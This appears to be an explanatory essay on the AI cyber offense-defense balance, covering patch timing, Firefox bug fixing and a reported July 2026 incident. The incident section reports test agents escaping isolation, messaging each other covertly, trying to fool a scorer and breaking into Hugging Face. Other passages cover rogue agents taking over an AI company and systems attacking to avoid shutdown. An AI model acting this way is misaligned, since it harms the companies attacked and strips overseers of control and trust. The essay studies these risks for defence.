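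An early rogue system may not have much time. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its developer to shut it down or replace it has reason to act while it is still weaker than its opponents, because a small chance of success is better than none. Defenders might therefore face weak and hasty attackers first and learn from them, but they can't count on superior numbers to deter an attack.

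Total resources also matter less than what each side gains from its effort. The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a contest in which the chance that a system fails depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. Each side compares the cost of effort with its stake in the outcome. If the defender has the lower cost relative to its stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker has the lower relative cost, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

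A rogue system that faces deletion has a great deal at stake and may need few extra resources to run more copies of itself. A small clinic has a tight budget and may see little risk. The clinic could lose to the system even if defenders as a whole are a hundred times richer.

### When extra effort favours attack, and when it favours defence

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe define the balance using a function F(A, D), which gives an attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. One measure of the balance is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment the attacker needs to reach a given level of success. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this ratio can change when both sides invest more in the same things, although people often treat it as fixed for a given technology.

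One of their examples is the search for zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, one unit of effort finds one flaw, and each side finds flaws at random. Up to the point where a side has found everything, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

A × (N − D)/N

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defenders have missed. The table applies the formula to a program with ten flaws. The last column gives the effort an attacker needs to find one zero-day on average, with the defenders' effort unchanged.

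| Effort by each side | Flaws defenders miss | Zero-days the attacker expects | Attacker's effort for one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | impossible |

When both sides do little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more to use. Past the halfway point, the defenders have found so many flaws that extra effort by both sides helps them more. If the defenders' effort is five, an attacker who works twice as hard can expect five zero-days, instead of 2.5 with equal effort. If the defenders find all ten flaws, it no longer matters how much better the attacker's AI is.

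Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany's plan exploited the gap. They think the defence would plausibly have done noticeably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

AI changes some of the formula's assumptions. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders. But the formula assumes a fixed stock of flaws, while programmers and AI agents keep adding new ones, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones arrive. The formula also ignores the time it takes to repair a flaw, because it counts a flaw as harmless once the defenders have found it.

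Defence gains the advantage only if defenders can cover nearly every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles. If each defending missile stops its target nine times in ten and every missile that gets past hits the ship, 100 attacking missiles against 100 defending ones produce ten hits, and 1,000 against 1,000 produce 100. The ship can't solve this by launching far more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so here more effort on both sides favours attack at every level.

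A finished program is closer to the first case, because it has a limited number of flaws. Attacks that trick employees into giving up passwords may be harder to exhaust. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave both these attacks and attacks with pathogens for later work.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no intrinsic offense-defense balance, and that strategy and politics largely decide their effect. Missile defences, for example, can make war more likely. The post accepts that some defensive technologies are very promising, especially in biology. Its warning applies best to rival states, because a state can bargain with a rival over missiles but may have nothing to offer a rogue system that expects to be deleted.

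### The best contributor and the weakest

According to CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), attackers have historically had a structural advantage in cyberspace because defenders must protect a vast number of targets and "attackers need only succeed once". How much this helps attackers depends on how different defenders' work combines.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two extreme cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Under the best-shot rule, everyone benefits from the largest single contribution. For example, if one team finds a flaw and writes a patch, every user can have it. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's protection is only as good as the smallest contribution. Installing the patch follows this rule if one unpatched machine lets an attacker into a shared network.

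Suppose a network has 500 systems, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being secure. The chance that all of them are secure is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

or less than 1 per cent. On average, five systems are open to attack. Raising each system to 99.9 per cent lifts the chance that all are secure to 61 per cent. To make it 99 per cent, each system would have to be 99.998 per cent secure.

The same arithmetic favours defenders under the best-shot rule. If 500 teams each have an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a fix, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 per cent.

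Whose adoption lag matters depends on whether the defenders who get AI first also protect everyone else. In the first section's invented example, a criminal had a window of two months against defenders with early access and seven months against those who relied on open models. If the early group's work protects everyone, as when a software maker updates all its customers automatically, the two-month window applies to all of them. If the attacker needs only one unprotected organisation, the seven-month window applies, and faster work by the early group doesn't shorten it.

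Defense against a software attack usually depends on both how soon the fastest defender produces a patch and how long the slowest takes to install it. Automatic updates help because they leave the slowest defenders with less to do.

The attacker's goal also matters. If it only needs to steal a password that works everywhere, one open system is enough. If it had to disable 20 of the 500 at once, it would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding that many open. But that figure depends heavily on the systems being independent. If all 500 run the same software and are secure or insecure together, the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of being able to take them all, and otherwise it can take none.

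Layered defences can protect a network with weak links. Suppose each system has a second barrier that stops 99 per cent of the attacks that get past the first. Each system is then 99.99 per cent secure, and the chance that all 500 hold rises from under 1 per cent to 95 per cent. Varian compares the best-shot rule to a city with several walls, where only the highest one matters. In a layered network, that rule applies within each system, but the weakest-link rule still applies across systems.

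The layers have to fail for different reasons. If half of the attacks that pass the first barrier also pass the second, each system is only 99.5 per cent secure, and the chance that all 500 hold is just 8 per cent. Two barriers that rely on the same AI model could easily have this problem.

Under the best-shot rule, defenders are also tempted to leave the work to someone else, while under the weakest-link rule they can see that their own failure would harm everyone, including themselves. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed experimentally that free riding was greatest under best-shot and least under weakest-link. Important software that everyone uses and nobody pays for is therefore at risk of neglect.

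In weakest-link defence, security depends on the defender who does the least. Varian shows that when defenders have unequal stakes, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of security for everyone, because the others gain nothing by doing more. Adding parties tends to make the system less reliable.

Where one party's work can protect everyone, he proposes that the law hold the party that can prevent failure most cheaply, possibly a software maker, liable for the others' losses. He would have the law set a standard of care where every party matters, and make those who fall below it pay.

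### Will defenders use the tools they have?

Defenders with access to a frontier model may still be unable to use it. When safeguards blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the July 2026 attack, the company used Z.ai's GLM instead, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

The developers shared responsibility with the government. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release. These limits also hinder criminals who use those models, but they do little against criminals who use open models and may not constrain a misaligned model inside the laboratory at all.

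However, Hugging Face did find a substitute. Developers can also exempt defenders they have checked, and governments can change the rules. Soon after the attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools, though Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort. The July restrictions look like a fixable cause of delay, but a hospital with no contacts among developers and nobody who can run an open model would have been delayed longer than Hugging Face.

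Byrnes's concern about caution is harder to fix with a rule change. A defending AI is most useful against a fast attacker if it can disconnect machines and change software without waiting for approval, but those powers also let it do the most damage if it makes a mistake. Defenders can reduce this risk by limiting the AI to steps they can easily reverse, such as isolating one computer. Giving it wider powers makes sense only if they trust it.

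### Can defenders trust their own AI?

Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, which AI agents carried out during an OpenAI test. In August 2026 she argued that a rogue group of agents could go on to take over the AI company. She explains the argument at length in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*.

The scenario begins with a group of perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents that no human started, running on the company's computers. Cotra thinks agents will quite likely be able to establish such a group within six months, if they can't already, unless security improves dramatically. She isn't predicting a takeover in that time. The company hands more and more of its research to AI and produces a new model every few weeks. The group wins over the new models or influences their training, so it becomes more capable as the company does. Eventually the group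 controls the company's AI development. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the company's models, which would give the group a route to physical power.

This would undermine the other premises as well. Suppose defenders hold 99 units of resources against a rogue system's one, and 60 of the 99 depend on a single company's AI. If the rogue system gains control of that AI, the defenders are left with 39 units against 61. Taylor's theorem then no longer guarantees them anything, because they have lost their majority. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have most of the world's computing power from 2028, so defenders could come to depend very heavily on one company.

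Defenders could also lose the ability to find out what happened. Cotra's team relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the agents' records. She says the investigation had no protection against that model lying or deliberately doing poor work. Current models make so many ordinary mistakes that a deliberate one might not seem suspicious.

Some critics reject the account of the July incident behind such fears. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, a response to an essay by Patel, Vivek Haldar calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, Venkatesh Rao describes a similar view among security sceptics, who blame exposed credentials, excessive privileges and a badly isolated test. If they are right, ordinary security work could prevent the first step of Cotra's argument. She partly agrees, since her six-month estimate depends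 on how good the company's security is, which she says she lacks the expertise and access to judge fully.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport cites research showing that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect how it reached its answer. The agents' messages are therefore weak evidence of their motives. Whatever those motives were, the agents broke into the systems, and a company that can't rely on written reasoning has one less way to notice a rogue group.

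Lawfare warns of "criti-hype", in which alarm about AI also advertises how powerful it is. That is a reason to be wary of how an AI company describes its own incidents. The concern applies less to Cotra, who works for a nonprofit evaluator.

These replies don't address the later steps of Cotra's argument, which have the least evidence. The agents in July barely considered what humans might do, and OpenAI's security staff quickly stopped a later group after its activity became conspicuous. Cotra thinks the agents' carelessness may have been specific to the situation. Slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice a rogue group, but in her view it wouldn't ensure that they did.

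A defender could reduce the danger by using models from several developers. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a thousand of them provide much less than a thousand independent checks. Patel argues that this strengthens the case for open models, because one with a different origin might be more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra doubts that open models can keep frontier systems in check, because she expects them to be much less capable, but she thinks one could serve as an inspector. The United States and China, for example, could train an open model together, audit the training, and send the model into each other's AI projects to check that the projects are safe.

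## In cybersecurity, do fixes arrive before attacks?

The race between attackers and defenders is easiest to time in software security, because public records show when many flaws, fixes and attacks appeared. In 2026 Mozilla used a restricted frontier model to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox, months before an open-weight model had similar hacking abilities. But attackers can learn from a published fix, and AI can now turn that fix into a working attack before users have received the update.

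### From discovery to installation

Before maintainers can start on a patch, someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to them.

AI has shortened the search for flaws more than any other step in fixing them. Early in 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 look for flaws in Firefox, and it reported the first after twenty minutes. While researchers checked that flaw and sent it to Mozilla, the model found fifty more ways to crash the software. In two weeks it found 22 flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

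Checking and fixing flaws still depends largely on people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some maintainers of open-source software asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already have a patch, so it probably understates the wait.

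AI can help companies fix flaws faster when they control the code. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their software. Open-source fixes took longer, largely because they usually depend on volunteers.

Some software makers also release fixes sooner than they used to. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. (An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some users haven't yet patched.) For the 18 Firefox fixes in the study, the median wait between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and its release to users was 19 days.

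Installing a patch adds more time. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organisation's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fairly fast, since companies typically take many weeks or months to deal with a flaw. Medical devices and industrial control systems can take even longer to patch, because they often have fixed maintenance dates or software that only the vendor can change.

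Attackers used to need weeks as well. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant of 25 flaws exploited after a fix was released, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16. AI has cut the time needed to build an exploit to hours.

| Step | Example from 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Claude Opus 4.6's first in Firefox | 20 minutes |
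| Patching it | Serious open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks on average |
| Releasing the patch | Firefox, from public code to release | 19 days (median) |
| Installing it | Windows Autopatch | 7 days to reach 90% of devices, 11 to force a restart |
| Building an exploit from the patch | Mythos Preview's first for Firefox | under 1 hour |

### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues that defenders should use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it. Matching what earlier frontier models could do keeps getting cheaper, so keeping a capability from criminals permanently would mean controlling more and more people and computers. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land comes under scrutiny because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

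Defenders can use frontier models for some of the preparation, such as building new abilities into widely used security products. Other work needs no AI, such as teaching power and water companies about the coming threats or planning how to recover from a major attack. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and better forecasts lengthen it by letting defenders start before the capability exists. But Toner accepts that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

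One such buffer lasted about twenty weeks, from the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to the open release of GLM-5.3 in late August. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight one, came out less than three months later, so a defender who had planned around that forecast would have been late.

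### Who got early access

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. From early April, about 50 organisations had access, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, adding power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, so they had it for at most twelve weeks before GLM-5.3's weights became public.

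OpenAI chose to give more defenders access, with safeguards that vary by tier. According to *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare essay by Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), by June its trusted access programme offered qualified defenders a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI also proposed extending the programme to partners in allied democracies.

Anthropic later moved in a similar direction. It already had a Cyber Verification Program, which exempts approved security professionals from some safeguards of the kind that blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October Anthropic had merged that programme with Glasswing into three tiers of access.

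### The defenders left out

Ee and Kraprayoon compare managed access to a quarantine, which gains time but cures no one. Many hospitals, utilities and port authorities run critical systems with little money or skilled staff for security. While human attackers were scarce, these organisations could often hope to be ignored, but cheap AI attacks would remove that protection.

Ee and Kraprayoon think access to a model wouldn't be enough for such organisations, because a hospital also needs people who can supervise the tool and connect it to old equipment without disrupting care. Security companies have little incentive to build products for small and varied customers. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install them. One American health agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools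 that find and patch flaws in hospitals.

Anthropic's expansion, announced six days before the essay, addressed part of the criticism by adding water and healthcare organisations. Many of the new partners also maintain software that others rely on, so their fixes can protect customers who have no access. But the two groups included only about 200 organisations, and Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

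The main argument against opening access faster is that it would also help attackers. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Nine days after Z.ai released its earlier model, GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get past the model's safeguards.

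That argument became much weaker for models at Mythos Preview's level once anyone could download GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do, but note that defenders can benefit from it too. Withholding a closed model of similar ability from a hospital now protects the hospital from few attackers. The argument still applies to newer models that have no open equivalent.

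### Firefox, the best case for defence

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released on 21 April. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview and the rest with other AI models or older methods. In total, Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the 423 bugs.

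CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* compares April's 423 fixes with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's post doesn't give that 14-month total, but its chart shows 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives an average of 21.5 a month for 2025. If January 2026 was like the months before it, the 14-month total was about 380 to 410, so the comparison is roughly right. April's total was almost twenty times the 2025 monthly average.

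Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Even with a high-severity bug, an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser, because Firefox has several layers of protection. Two of the bugs Mozilla has described in detail were 15 and 20 years old.

Those layers also stopped some of the AI's attempts. Mozilla had redesigned one part of the browser after researchers repeatedly found ways through it. When its engineers read the models' logs, they saw many failed attempts to use the same route. The redesign had protected users from a whole class of flaws, including any not yet found.

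The work went quickly partly because Mozilla had prepared for it. After Anthropic reported the first flaws in February, Mozilla built a system in which AI models search the code and test their own findings. The system first used Claude Opus 4.6, and Mozilla could then switch it to Mythos Preview with little effort. Mozilla took less than three months to adopt this approach and complete the first mass repair. More than 100 people contributed code, a number few open-source projects could match.

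Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", in a statement quoted by Willison. Attackers have long had an advantage because they could spend months of skilled work finding one flaw that automated tools had missed. In a longer excerpt quoted by the blogger Nick R.J., Holley argues that this advantage shrinks if AI can cheaply find every kind of flaw that people can.

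The argument resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders win by finding all of a program's flaws first. Firefox hasn't reached that point. Mozilla said in its post that more flaws remained, and in November EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported a further 81. Some of those may be in code written after April. Others may be old flaws that only a stronger model could find, in which case defenders have to repeat the search each time models improve.

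### Attacks built from fixes

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Xiao and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested how well AI models could use this information. Given 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight. It finished the first in under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the next best of the models they tested, built two.

The models then received 21 Windows patches without the source code, which Microsoft keeps private. Mythos Preview built eight full exploit chains, each of which gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model completed one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them. An organisation that uses such ratings to decide what to patch first may therefore be leaving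 the wrong flaws until last.

Both tests were easier than a real attack. The Firefox test used one component without the full browser's protections, and in the Windows test the attacker already had an account on the machine. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards on its public models. A criminal would still have to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection.

Epoch AI later ran a more realistic test with an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model defeated all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public on each version's release day. Visiting a web page would have been enough to send the attacker a file from the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours.

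The low price excludes more than $100,000 that Epoch AI spent on preparation and experiments. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw, which wasn't public. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying. The result therefore shows that Firefox users had to wait too long for fixes that were already public, but not that every browser is open to such attacks.

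Defenders can shorten that wait without better AI. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a week is still much longer than GLM-5.3 needed.

### Flaws found faster than anyone can fix them

Researchers and companies recorded more than twice as many new flaws in 2026 as in 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the standard public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), by 13 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the year's entries to AI-assisted searching. But part of the rise is because more organisations can now issue catalogue numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks.

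Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws shows that fixes lag far behind discoveries. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). A separate ledger listed 5,087 as reported to maintainers and 217 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 fixed and another 4,866 reported.

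Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to its Project Glasswing total but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure". In the spring, the security expert Bruce Schneier had objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain.

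The figure of 217 is too low, however. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Even that is only about 12 per cent of the number reported, though neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells data on vulnerabilities.

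One reason is that many reports aren't worth a maintainer's time. Of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it receives so many. An attacker can now read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

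Better checking can help. Cornelißen runs a small project that verifies every AI finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 reports. But checking takes people's time, which Anthropic also lacks. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by October.

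Waiting is risky because other people can find the same flaws. The number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in under two months. Those were flaws that someone else had reported or fixed, so the count leaves out any found only by criminals, who would have kept quiet.

### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of known flaws, and VulnCheck says that share has stayed stable. But the total number of known flaws is much larger in 2026, so the same share would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws so far that year, compared with about 670 in 2025.

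Other counts have risen too. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had almost doubled. *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the US government's list of exploited flaws had gained 324 entries by 27 November, 45 per cent more than the 224 added by the same point in 2025.

None of these figures shows how much of the increase is due to AI. Zero Day Clock warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because changes in who can issue catalogue numbers affect only the number published. The security company Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked from July to September. People still chose the targets in the documented cases.

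Attackers have so far made little use of flaws found by AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that about 1 per cent of such flaws had been exploited, and VulnCheck knows of attacks on two of the 442 flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Defenders may have fixed the dangerous flaws before attackers could use them, or many may never have been dangerous. These flaws are also recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

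For the small share of flaws that attackers exploit, the attack often comes before the fix is in place, even at organisations that patch quickly. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in those three months, and attacks began an average of three days after the flaw became public (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Windows Autopatch, by comparison, takes seven days to reach most of its devices.

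### Firefox's exposure window

Firefox's dates give two very different exposure windows, one for flaws that Mozilla found early and another for fixes it has published since.

Fixes for the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 reached users 14 days after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. Criminals who depended on open models had to wait for GLM-5.3, until about 143 days after the announcement. Their window was therefore about −129 days (14 − 143), meaning that users who restarted their browser at some point in those four months had the fixes before these criminals had the model. A rogue system with Mythos Preview's abilities would have had the 14 days to exploit the flaws, plus however long the model had existed before the announcement.

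Epoch AI's tests show that defenders were in a much worse position by autumn. Six Firefox versions covered 40 days, just under a week each. If an attacker with GLM-5.3 had started work on each version's release day and taken between half a day and two days to build the attack, someone who installed every update immediately would still have been exposed on 28 to 37 of the 40 days. The length of exposure depended on Mozilla's release schedule rather than on how quickly users installed updates. Epoch AI found no sign that anyone attacked this way, and an attacker would first have had to repeat Epoch AI's expensive preparation.

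### What a year of mass discovery does

Finding more flaws means publishing more fixes, and each fix can help an attacker until users have it. The average number of fixes waiting for release is the rate at which they appear times the wait. At 21.5 fixes a month and a wait of 19 days, about 14 fixes are public but unreleased at any time. At April's rate of 423 a month, there would be about 270. Weekly releases would cut that to about 100, still about seven times the original 14.

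Leaving flaws unfixed is no safer in the long run, because attackers can find them too. The trade-off depends on how likely an attack is before and after a fix becomes public. As an invented example, attackers might have a daily chance of 0.001 per cent of finding and using a hidden flaw, rising to 0.1 per cent once the fix is public.

| What happens to the flaw | Chance of attack within a year |
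|---|---|
| It stays hidden | 0.4% |
| The fix becomes public and users install it after 10 days | 1.0% |
| The fix becomes public and users install it after 3 days | 0.3% |
| It stays hidden, but better AI makes attackers ten times as likely to find it | 3.6% |
| The fix becomes public and users never install it | 31% |

If users take ten days to install the fix, fixing the flaw more than doubles the risk in the first year. Fixing lowers the total risk only after a little under three years, because the hidden flaw would have remained dangerous, and some of Firefox's had been there for 15 or 20 years. If users install the fix within three days, or if AI makes hidden flaws much easier to find, fixing is safer from the first year.

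The last row describes equipment that nobody can easily update, such as an old hospital scanner. A fix that never reaches the scanner doesn't protect it, but attackers still learn where the flaw is. Finding flaws in bulk can therefore make a self-updating browser safer over time but the scanner more vulnerable, unless the hospital disconnects it, shields it from the rest of the network or replaces it.

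## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. That makes them a misaligned rogue system rather than a misused one. Most of them ran on a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Hugging Face detected the attack, cut the agents off, and used a weaker open-weight model to work out what they had done.

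### Why the agents attacked

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for ways to cheat.

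OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests did so. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month.

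Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' messages and written reasoning, think instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents were already confident that their own task had no solution. They recognised the attack was outside their instructions, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

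On either account, the agents wanted very little of what Hugging Face stores.

### A weekend inside Hugging Face

The table combines OpenAI's dates with daily counts of agent actions from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The counts include only actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct.

| Date (UTC) | Events | Agents' actions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after a short pause | |
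| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board | |
| 9 July | Agents set up a base on an outside machine | 3,779 |
| 10 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials on the public web | 1,135 |
| 11 July (Saturday) | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems | 7,677 |
| 12 July | Agents reach several groups of servers and download private data | 3,892 |
| 13 July (Monday) | Agents copy source code, and Hugging Face cuts them off | 1,130 |
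| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents they were | |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own systems and starts stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible | |

The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to a passage from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Some reports give four days or more. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the longer figure covers the whole campaign, including the two days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

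The agents first ran their own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers on Saturday afternoon. Less than 13 hours later, by OpenAI's account, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts by the agents to reach stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still got one file of secrets containing 136 keys. They also gained permission to change the company's source code. Hugging Face found no sign that any altered software had reached users, or that the agents had accessed any customer content beyond five datasets, which were apparently connected to hacking tests like ExploitGym.

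### AI on the defenders' side

AI helped detect the attack. Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the security alerts that matter. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting several signals and flagging the break-in.

The alarm could have come sooner, though. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests that the agents went undetected for most of the weekend. Several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but noze reports that the alerts didn't get high enough priority. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a study of the incident for security chiefs, explains in an article for the training institute SANS that each early probe looked too minor to escalate. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

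The team then had to find out what the attacking agents had done. It had a record of more than 17,000 events, most of them failed attempts. The team used AI agents to go through the whole record, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched and separate real damage from false leads. Hugging Face says this took hours, when such work usually takes days.

AI also helped the team read traffic that the attackers had disguised. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after decoding. Any credential that the team missed, and so failed to replace, could have let the attackers back in.

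While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine they had used as a base, according to a company summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. An attacker that secured that machine better would have left the defenders' AI with less to analyse.

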